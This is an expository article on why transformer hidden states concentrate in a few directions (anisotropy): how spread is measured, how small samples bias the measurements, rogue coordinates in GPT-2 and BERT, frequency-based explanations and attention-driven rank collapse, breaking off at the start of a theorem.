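# Why transformer hidden states concentrate in a few directions, and what that means for reading them

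## What hidden states are and how their spread is measured

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer stores each piece of text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It updates that vector layer by layer and computes the probabilities of the next word from the final version. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. Researchers who study the inside of a model mostly compare these vectors, search them for a property such as the language of the text, or break them into simpler parts.

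Hidden states are spread unevenly through the space available to them. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but the hidden states of unrelated words often point roughly the same way, and much of their variation lies along a handful of directions. This unevenness is called anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers first saw it as a defect because it spoils similarity comparisons and complicates the search for properties. Later work casts some doubt on that view, since perfectly even spaces do not always suit clustered data, and methods that deliberately shape the space during training can favour more anisotropy.

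Papers also use the word "collapse" for several different things: a direction that all the vectors share, a few directions that carry most of the variance, tokens whose vectors become alike, and a low dimension at small distances. Published dimension counts range from under 3 to about 90 per cent of the number of components in the vector. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the choice of vectors and formula. The same cloud of points can have about 4 dimensions by one standard formula and 88 by another.

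### From a token to a hidden state

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's starting vector (some models also add a vector for its position). The row's length is the model's width, which is 768 in OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The word "bank" starts from the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, so the model's layers have to distinguish the two meanings.

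Each layer contains an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of full width and adds it to the old one. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes one layer's update of a token's vector as a plain sum. In simplified notation it reads

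$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_H) + m$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the token's hidden states before and after the layer, $a_1$ to $a_H$ are the contributions of the $H$ attention heads, which are parallel units in the attention block, and $m$ is the output of the MLP block. The running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centers its account of transformers on it. Because the blocks only add to the stream, a vector that an early block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. One block can therefore give the hidden states a common direction that lasts for many layers.

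Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that acts on it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. The coordinate axes therefore have no special status, and a sensible measure of spread should give the same answer after a rotation.

Each head usually works at a reduced size, equal to the width divided by the number of heads (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*). The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so each head has size 64. To process one token, a head multiplies the hidden states of that token and all earlier ones by a matrix that maps each from 768 numbers to a value vector of 64. It uses two more matrices to compute a query for the current token and a key for every token so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by $\sqrt{64}$,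 and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. It averages the value vectors with those weights, and a last matrix converts the resulting 64 numbers back to 768. Papers describe the incoming multiplications as "reading" from the stream and the outgoing one as "writing" to it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that both are linear projections with learned weights.

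Because a head's output passes through 64 numbers, its contribution always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, whatever the text. Twelve such subspaces would fill all 768 dimensions if none overlapped, but nothing in the architecture prevents overlap. The MLP block has no such bottleneck. It typically expands the vector to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and projects the result back.

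Normalisation also matters to anyone who measures hidden states. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how modern models rescale the vector before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Geometrically, the subtraction projects the vector onto a hyperplane and the division moves it onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width. Llama 2 and other recent models leave out the subtraction. The block works on the normalised copy while the residual stream keeps its own length, so researchers who measure before normalisation and researchers who measure after it have different clouds in front of them. (The average here runs over the coordinates of a single vector. It is unrelated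 to the average over tokens, which matters far more for anisotropy.)

### The cloud and its variances

Suppose a researcher runs a model on many texts, takes the hidden states of $N$ tokens at one layer, and stacks them as the rows $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of a matrix. Each row is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and together they form a cloud. The mean of the cloud is $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$. Subtracting $\mu$ from every row centres the cloud on the origin. The covariance matrix

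$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

holds the variance of every coordinate on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

Principal component analysis rotates the axes to fit the cloud. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on through all $d$. These directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the variances along them, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, are its eigenvalues. Many papers instead use the singular values of the centred data matrix, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{N\lambda_i}$, which are proportional to the standard deviations. Using singular values instead of variances changes dimension counts severalfold.

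The mean and the variances divide the size of the cloud between them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i$$

In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) computed both parts for the occurrences of single words in the sixth layer of BERT, an early Google language model. For "winked", the squared length of the mean was 404.5 and the total variance was 81.1; for "once", they were 239.9 and 254.2. The average squared length of the hidden states is nearly the same for both words, but those for "winked" are close together and far from the origin, while those for "once" vary widely with the context.

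### Formulas for spread

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The most common measure of anisotropy is its average over many random pairs of tokens. For vectors in random directions the average is zero, and in 768 dimensions the similarity of a single pair is typically within about 0.04 of zero. For hidden states of large language models, the value is usually between 0 and 1, according to *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026).

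Other measures use only the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The simplest is the share of variance in the first component, $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$. Dimension counts try to compress the whole list of eigenvalues into one number, and Del Giudice (2020) states the idea behind them: summarise the data by an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance along each. That number need not be whole. The participation ratio computes it as

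$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ directions have the same variance $v$ and the others have none, this is $(kv)^2/(kv^2) = k$, as it should be.

In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, reached such a number by way of entropy. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

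$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

When $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the effective rank is $k$, so a single nonzero singular value gives an entropy of zero and an effective rank of 1. The effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank of the matrix. Roy and Vetterli wrote for signal processing engineers, and *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) later used their formula, with a tiny constant added for numerical stability, to judge image models without labelled data. Papers on language models now use both names, effective rank and RankMe.

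Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, wanted a score between 0 and 1 for how evenly a cloud uses its space. Their procedure turns the cloud onto its principal axes, lists the variances as a vector, rescales that vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, and measures its distance from the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ that a perfectly even cloud would have. Further steps convert the distance into a fraction of dimensions in use. All this simplifies a great deal. Bernas and colleagues worked through the algebra for a variant of the score and arrived at a closed form, and the same algebra goes through for the original:

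$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1}$$

IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale, so reporting both adds no information. The score remains in wide use; *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) uses it to describe the layers of large language models. Bernas and colleagues warn that the score cannot identify the directions that carry the variance, because two clouds with the same variances along entirely different directions get identical scores. This limitation applies to every measure built on eigenvalues alone.

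Two other measures use distances between points. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. For example, a thread coiled through 768 dimensions has intrinsic dimension 1. Correlation dimension measures how quickly the share of point pairs within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. It is the slope of that share plotted against distance, with both axes logarithmic.

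### A cloud with 100 directions

Consider a centred cloud with variance 100 along one direction and variance 1 along each of 99 others. The total variance is 199, so the first component holds just over half of it. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{(100 + 99)^2}{100^2 + 99} = \frac{39601}{10099} \approx 3.9$$

The squares in the denominator produce this low figure. There the dominant direction contributes 10,000 and the other 99 directions contribute 99 between them.

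For the effective rank the singular values are proportional to 10 for the dominant direction and 1 for each of the rest, with a sum of 109. The dominant direction now has a share of 10/109, about 9 per cent, where by variance it had 50. The entropy is

$$\frac{10}{109}\ln\frac{109}{10} + 99 \cdot \frac{1}{109}\ln 109 \approx 0.22 + 4.26 = 4.48$$

and $e^{4.48}$ is about 88.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) attributes disagreements between the two counts to entropy, which gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues. Entropy explains only part of the gap here. Roy and Vetterli's definition applies to any matrix, and they illustrate it with the covariance matrix of two strongly correlated variables. The singular values of a covariance matrix are the variances themselves. For the variances 100, 1, 1 and so on, switching to the entropy formula raises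 the count from 3.9 to about 20, and taking the square roots of the variances first raises it further to 88. A reader who sees the term "effective rank" therefore has to check whether it was computed from the variances or from their square roots.

Which count is better depends on the use. The dot product of two random points in this cloud has an average square of $\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = 10099$, and 99 per cent of that comes from the dominant direction. For any method that relies on raw dot products, the cloud is close to one-dimensional, and the participation ratio is the better guide. A method that can rescale directions before using them can use all 100, so 88 is closer. The leading four components hold 52 per cent of the variance here, and reaching 90 per cent takes 81, so a participation ratio of 3.9 does not mean that four components reproduce the cloud.

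### The effect of a shared mean

Now move the whole cloud away from the origin by adding the same vector $\mu$ to every point. Two random points become $\mu + e$ and $\mu + e'$, with independent deviations $e$ and $e'$ that average to zero. Their expected dot product is $\|\mu\|^2$, and their expected squared length is $\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i$. As long as the lengths do not vary too much,

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

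With $\|\mu\|^2 = 1791$, nine times the total variance of 199, the average cosine rises from 0 to about 0.9. The covariance matrix does not change, because it is computed after subtracting the mean. However, a researcher who forgets to centre the hidden states treats the mean as an extra, very large direction of variance. If the mean is at right angles to the dominant direction, the results are as follows.

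| Measure | Centred cloud | Same cloud with its mean left in |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0 | about 0.9 |
| Share of the first component | 50% | 90% |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 88 | 45 |
| IsoScore | 0.03 | 0.03 (the formula always centres) |

Wang and colleagues centre their data before computing the effective rank, but the RankMe formula of Garrido and colleagues does not include centring.

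Rudman and colleagues concluded that average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy, because isotropy, as they define it, is a property of the covariance. In their tests, points from a distribution with equal variance in every direction looked more anisotropic by cosine as their mean moved away from zero. Points from a two-dimensional distribution with variances 75 and 1 looked perfectly isotropic by cosine when the mean was zero, because as many of them lay on one side of the origin as on the other. Real hidden states have means far from zero. For GPT-2 on a sample of Wikipedia text, they found mean coordinates between −32.36 and 198.19, and the largest alone adds about 39,000 to the squared length of the mean.

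The argument is right about definitions, but the shared direction still inflates similarities when raw hidden states are compared by angle, whatever the effect is called. A high average cosine and a lopsided covariance are separate findings, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Small samples

A dimension count from too few tokens comes out too low. The simplest reason is that $N$ centred points span at most $N-1$ directions, so 50 tokens cannot give a count above 49, however wide the space is. But counts well below that limit are also biased downward. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) worked out the size of this bias for the participation ratio in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

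A simplified version of their reasoning needs only dot products. Scale the centred vectors to length one. The participation ratio is then one divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of inputs. For two different inputs in a cloud with true participation ratio $\gamma$, that square averages $1/\gamma$. But the usual calculation also pairs each input with itself, and every such pair gives 1. With $P$ inputs, $P$ of the $P^2$ pairs are of this kind, and they add about $1/P$ to the average. Chun and colleagues derive the general rule

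$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

for vectors of similar length and large $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$. $Q$ is the number of sampled neurons. It matters in brain recordings, where experimenters reach only a few of the neurons in a region, and drops out for language models, where every coordinate is available.

Small samples also shrink the differences between layers. By this formula, 48 inputs give an estimate of about 8 when the true participation ratio is 10, about 32 when it is 100, and about 46 when it is 1,000. The tenfold gap between the last two shrinks to a factor of about 1.4.

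Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by averaging only over distinct inputs, in both the numerator and the denominator. They tested this on Llama 3 with sentences in nine languages, 483 per language, representing each sentence by the hidden state of its last token. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate fell far below the corrected one, but it kept the same broad profile across layers, rising towards the middle and declining afterwards. This gives some support to older studies that compared layers on a fixed sample, though their absolute numbers are less reliable.

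IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, so it has the same bias. Rudman and colleagues found that it fell slightly below 1 on perfectly even data as the number of dimensions rose. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* computes the score from 5,000 tokens per layer. At that sample size, a true participation ratio of 1,000 would be measured as about 833. Larger samples make the problem negligible. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 samples were enough for a stable effective rank in their image models, and Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation.

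Average cosine similarity is much less affected by sampling noise, because it is a simple average. With 1,000 independent pairs, its standard error cannot exceed about 0.03. Rudman and colleagues drew 250,000 pairs and found language models much more isotropic by cosine than earlier papers had. They suspected that sampling noise had affected studies with as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise that small cannot explain a large gap, and differences in how the studies chose tokens or processed the vectors seem more likely causes.

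### Tools for reading hidden states

Researchers use cosine similarity both to describe a whole cloud of hidden states and to compare individual ones. The comparison relies on the assumption that tokens with similar meanings or roles have vectors separated by a small angle.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether it can decode a property such as a word's part of speech. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix with one column for each possible answer. If a probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

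Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states for the same tokens, for instance from two models of different width. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, use the linear form

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the centred data matrices and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. As Ben-Artzy and Schwartz point out, the leading eigenvalues weigh heavily in it, and the cloud with 100 directions shows how heavily. Two models with such clouds, whose tokens agree perfectly along the dominant direction and are unrelated along the other 99, would have a CKA of 10000/10099, or 0.99.

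A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a hidden state, or the output of a single block, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each dictionary entry stands for something a person can recognise. Wang and colleagues use a version that scores every entry, keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets the others to zero and adds up the corresponding directions. Entries that almost never activate are called dead features; Wang and colleagues count an entry as dead if it stays at zero over 10 million tokens. Training minimises the squared difference between the original vector and its reconstruction, so at the start of training, a direction with a hundred times the variance of another contributes a hundred times as much to the error.

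## GPT-2 and BERT: hidden states that point the same way

Much of the debate about anisotropy in language models goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), although the paper's aim was to find out how strongly a word's hidden state depends on the sentence around it. The study covered ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers and no attention, and the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. BERT learns to fill in masked words from the context on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next token from the text before it.

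At every layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarities between the uncentred vectors of 1,000 randomly chosen word occurrences. The words came from sentences in public tests of sentence similarity, and each word occurred in at least five contexts. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply and was close to 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic with depth, though not at every step: BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher average than its last. The average was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its spelling alone. ELMo has no attention, so a model can be anisotropic without attention, which matters for the later comparison of transformers with Mamba.

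### Correcting for the baseline

The similarity between two hidden states has to be judged against the average for random words. If that average is a cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than a typical pair of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average from the similarity between occurrences of the same word. This corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and nearly vanished in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors.

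Subtraction removes only part of the problem, however. With a shared mean $\mu$ and total variance $V$, the baseline is roughly $b = \|\mu\|^2/(\|\mu\|^2+V)$. If a researcher would find a self-similarity of $s$ after centring, the corrected value is

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2 + sV}{\|\mu\|^2+V} - b = s\,(1-b)$$

A centred self-similarity of 0.5 gives a corrected value of 0.2 when the baseline is 0.6, but only 0.025 when the baseline is 0.95. The corrected value therefore approaches zero as the baseline approaches 1, even if the words keep their identity.

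Ethayarajh's inference that no static vector could replace a word's hidden states needs similar caution. It was based on their first principal component, which on average explained less than 5 per cent of their variance after correction. For GPT-2, the uncorrected share was about 30 per cent in layers 2 to 11. But occurrences of the same word had cosines above 0.6 in many of those layers, so the share there should have exceeded 60 per cent if the mean had not been subtracted. Ethayarajh must therefore have centred the vectors, so the test left out the word's average vector, the most obvious static replacement.

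In GPT-2, the hidden states of words from the same sentence were no more similar than those of words from different sentences. The common direction is therefore shared by the model's hidden states in general, and a high average cosine does not show that the hidden states within each sentence are becoming more alike.

### A few coordinates out of 768

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the source of the similarity by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

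$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Each coordinate's contribution is its term in the cosine, averaged over many random pairs, and the contributions add up to the average cosine. The analysis covered GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet, a model of the same period, all with 12 layers and a width of 768. It used 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia, again without centring.

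| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | $r^2$ without the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 |

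In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08. Layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, so the axes are not quite interchangeable. If a model could rotate its residual stream freely, there would be no reason for a single coordinate to stand out like this.

The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in cosine from pair to pair that the remaining 767 coordinates still account for. A coordinate with a large but constant value adds the same amount to every cosine and leaves the ranking of pairs intact. The largest coordinate in GPT-2's layer 11 behaves roughly like that. In BERT's layer 11, by contrast, removing one coordinate almost completely changes which pairs count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel also removed three and five coordinates, which lowered that share to 0.23 in GPT-2's last layer.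 Their published values for three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, which looks like an error, so the results for a single coordinate are safer to rely on.

They concluded that anisotropy comes from a few "rogue" dimensions, not from the whole space. This is convincing for the upper layers, but not for GPT-2's embedding layer. The average cosine there is 0.48, and the three largest coordinates contribute only 16 per cent of it, so the tokens share a direction spread across many coordinates.

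With the five largest coordinates removed, two occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than two random words in every layer of all four models. Much of the apparent loss of word identity in the upper layers Ethayarajh studied therefore came from how similarity was measured.

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred remedy is to standardise the vectors: subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They tested it against human ratings of 4,577 word pairs, representing each word by its average over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardised vectors agreed better with the ratings in nearly all layers, with BERT's early layers as the exception. The late layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, now did as well as the middle ones or better. Subtracting the mean alone helped most models but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates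 also have exceptionally high variance. (The section on whitening covers whether removing anisotropy helps more generally.)

The coordinates that dominate the cosine may have little effect on the model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed. In BERT, the mismatch between the coordinates' influence on the cosine and their influence on predictions was smaller. These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. A later section covers the first token's extreme vector in Pythia and Llama.

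### Clusters, and larger models

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the embedding spaces of models such as BERT and ERNIE. They argued that the space is isotropic when viewed in terms of these structures. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) summarises their finding as local isotropy, meaning that the vectors are spread more evenly within a neighbourhood than across the whole space.

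Both descriptions can hold at once, because the covariance of a clustered cloud is the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

With $K$ clusters, the between-cluster part of the covariance has at most $K-1$ directions. Two round clusters far apart therefore produce one dominant direction, although neither cluster has one by itself. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, a 2024 paper, shows that a perfectly even IsoScore requires the absence of clusters, so it also conflicts with linear classification. Centring a cluster brings its average cosine close to zero whatever its shape, so evidence for evenness inside clusters has to come from the covariance.

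These early results are mostly from models that are tiny by current standards. Newer measurements confirm that high baselines are common, but the pattern across layers varies by model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a sudden rise in cosine similarity at the second layer of Llama models, followed by a fall, whereas GPT-2 has its steepest rise at the end. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) tested models that turn a whole text into one vector, feeding them each vocabulary token as a separate text. The average cosine was 0.26 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and 0.85 for KaLM-v1.5. Differences can be much larger in the embedding space. Among six recent large models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found about 60 times as much anisotropy there in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model.

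### How the loss pushes rare words together

The best-known explanation starts with how the model predicts a word. The model takes the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with an output vector $w_k$ for every word $k$, and softmax turns the results into probabilities $p_k$. Many models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for these output vectors and for the tokens' starting vectors. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a translation transformer with such a shared matrix and found positive cosines between nearly all pairs of word vectors.

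Training lowers $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct word. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each output vector as follows:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - p_k)\,h$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The correct word's vector moves towards $h$, and every other word's vector moves away from $h$ in proportion to that word's probability. A word that is correct once in a million positions gets one pull and 999,999 small pushes. Rare words get almost the same pushes because those pushes come from the same hidden states, so their vectors drift in the same direction. The pushes weaken as the words become less probable, but a word's vector is pulled back only when the word occurs.

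The drift has a consistent direction if some vector $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Gao and colleagues prove that such a vector exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all. For a word that never occurs in the training text, the loss then keeps falling however far the word's embedding $w_k$ moves along $v$.

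They also argue that layer normalisation practically guarantees this condition. The subtraction step makes each vector's coordinates sum to zero, so after the learned scales $g_j$ and shifts $b_j$ every hidden state satisfies

$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all tokens, so all the hidden states lie on one hyperplane. This hyperplane passes through the origin only if the constant is zero, which training doesn't require. The constant could still be tiny, in which case the hidden states would share only a small component in the guaranteed direction. The argument also doesn't apply to models like Llama 2 that don't subtract the mean, although their hidden states may lie to one side of the origin for other reasons.

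To extend the argument to words that occur rarely, Gao and colleagues split the loss into two parts, one from the sentences without a given word and one from the few sentences with it. If the second part is small enough and the first is strongly convex (it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount), the best vector for the word stays near the best vector for a word that never occurs. Almost all sentences contain neither of two rare words, so the first part is nearly the same for both and their best vectors end up close together. The proof holds all other parameters fixed, but real training changes them too.

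As a test, they added a penalty on the average cosine between word vectors. The vectors spread out, and the English–German translation score rose from 27.30 to 28.38 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The crowding was therefore avoidable, at least in that model. The experiment is weak evidence on whether frequency caused the crowding, because the penalty separates the vectors whatever the cause.

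Ethayarajh measured hidden states rather than output vectors, but two links between them seem plausible. First, the loss moves the hidden state $h$ towards the correct word's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the output vectors. If rare words share a direction, a hidden state can lower the probability of thousands of them at once by pointing the opposite way. Second, where input and output share a matrix, the crowded vectors are also the starting points of the residual stream. The broad common direction in GPT-2's embedding layer fits the second link, but neither link explains why single coordinates dominate in higher layers.

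### Outlier coordinates and token frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) looked for single coordinates that have unusually large layer normalisation parameters in layer after layer and whose removal does unusual damage. The BERT version they used has two, numbers 308 and 381. Setting both to zero in all 12 layers affects only 48 parameters out of 110 million, but it reduced accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. Removing two random coordinates made no difference.

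This looks at odds with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that rogue coordinates hardly matter to the output. But they intervened in one layer at a time, and their clearest cases were GPT-2 and XLNet. Zeroing a coordinate whose normal value is far from zero also shifts every hidden state greatly, so the resulting damage doesn't prove that the coordinate holds much information. In support of this reading, Puccetti and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a BERT model recovers completely if its outliers are removed before it is trained on a task.

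When BERT was run on Wikipedia text, the size of each outlier coordinate correlated with how often the token occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, with or without BERT's special marker tokens. For coordinate 381, it was strongest in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most harm. For coordinate 308, it was strongest in the early layers, but removing the coordinate harmed masked-word prediction most in layers near the end. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often.

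These correlations do not establish that the outliers are "driven by frequency". Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in a vision transformer, which has no words. Removing two coordinates lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent. They found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and suggest this may be because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

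### Movement and gradients during training

Bernas and colleagues measured how much each token's embedding moved during training. They collected the embedding at successive checkpoints after the early warm-up phase and calculated its average distance from its mean position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. The correlation was only about −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT model and about +0.1 in the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's masked-word training, or its deliberate balancing of languages, weakens the effect.

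Frequent tokens also tend to have shorter embeddings, so part of the correlation may reflect scale. If two vectors move by the same percentage of their length, one that is half as long covers half the distance. A token that moves little also doesn't have to point in the same direction as others. The result shows that frequency affects how embeddings settle, but it doesn't show that frequency makes hidden states anisotropic.

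In their other experiment, Bernas and colleagues gathered hidden states from early checkpoints of ten models, centred them, and used principal component analysis to find the leading directions. They then compared the gradient along those directions with the gradient along an equal number of directions at right angles to them. At the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT, the leading directions received 21 times as much gradient energy per dimension as the others early in training, and 2.3 times as much late in training. Early ratios of ten or more were common across the models. Bernas and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which training strengthens the directions that already dominate, and later layers then depend on them more.

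A large ratio is to be expected even without such a loop. The gradient they measure is a sum over tokens,

$$B = \sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j-\mu)^{\top}$$

where $x_j$ is a hidden state and $\delta_j$ is the error signal from the layers above. If the error signals were random and unrelated to the hidden states, the expected energy of $B$ along a direction would still grow with the variance of the hidden states in that direction. The leading principal components have the most variance by definition. The measurements therefore confirm that gradients are largest where hidden states already vary most, but they do not show that this creates the imbalance or makes it worse.

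None of these studies tested the effect of frequency directly by training otherwise identical models on texts with different token frequencies. The closest comparison is between EuroBERT, which was trained on balanced data, and Pythia and SmolLM2, but EuroBERT also has a different training objective. The argument that frequency is a cause is strongest for the output vectors of rare words, because the way training pushes those vectors follows directly from the loss. The evidence linking frequency to the shared direction in the hidden states is still correlational, and the outliers in a vision transformer suggest that the architecture is part of the cause.

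## Networks made only of attention: how averaging makes tokens alike

Attention is an obvious candidate for an architectural cause of anisotropy. A head's output is a weighted average of token vectors, and averages lie closer together than the vectors being averaged. If every layer did only this, all the tokens of a text would end up with the same vector. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. Much of the theory is about what prevents it in working transformers.

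### Two tokens

Take a text of two tokens whose vectors are single numbers, 0 and 1. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other a weight of 0.25. One layer of attention moves them to

$$0.75\cdot 0 + 0.25\cdot 1 = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\cdot 0 + 0.75\cdot 1 = 0.75$$

Each layer halves the gap, so after ten layers it is about 0.001, while the mean stays at 0.5.

A real transformer also has a skip connection, which adds the attention output to the old vector. With it, the tokens move to 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 and 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. The gap grows from 1 to 1.5, but the mean doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the gap relative to the mean shrinks by a factor of 0.75. The relative gap matters more because normalisation rescales the vectors. The tokens still collapse, but more slowly, with the relative gap halving about every 2.4 layers.

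The example leaves out the value and output matrices, which transform the average before the head writes it to the stream. Suppose they just multiply it by a number $v$. The relative gap then changes at each layer by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + v/2}{1 + v}$$

For $v = 1$ this factor is 0.75 again. For $v = -0.5$ it is 1.5, so the tokens move apart relative to their mean. Without the skip connection, $v$ multiplies the gap and the mean equally, so the factor is 0.5 for any nonzero $v$. In this example, the skip connection lets the learned weights counteract the averaging.

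### The theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that collapse can be far faster than halving. Their theorem covers networks of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, in which every token attends to every other. The hidden states of one sequence form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the residual measures how far $X$ is from the nearest matrix with identical rows:

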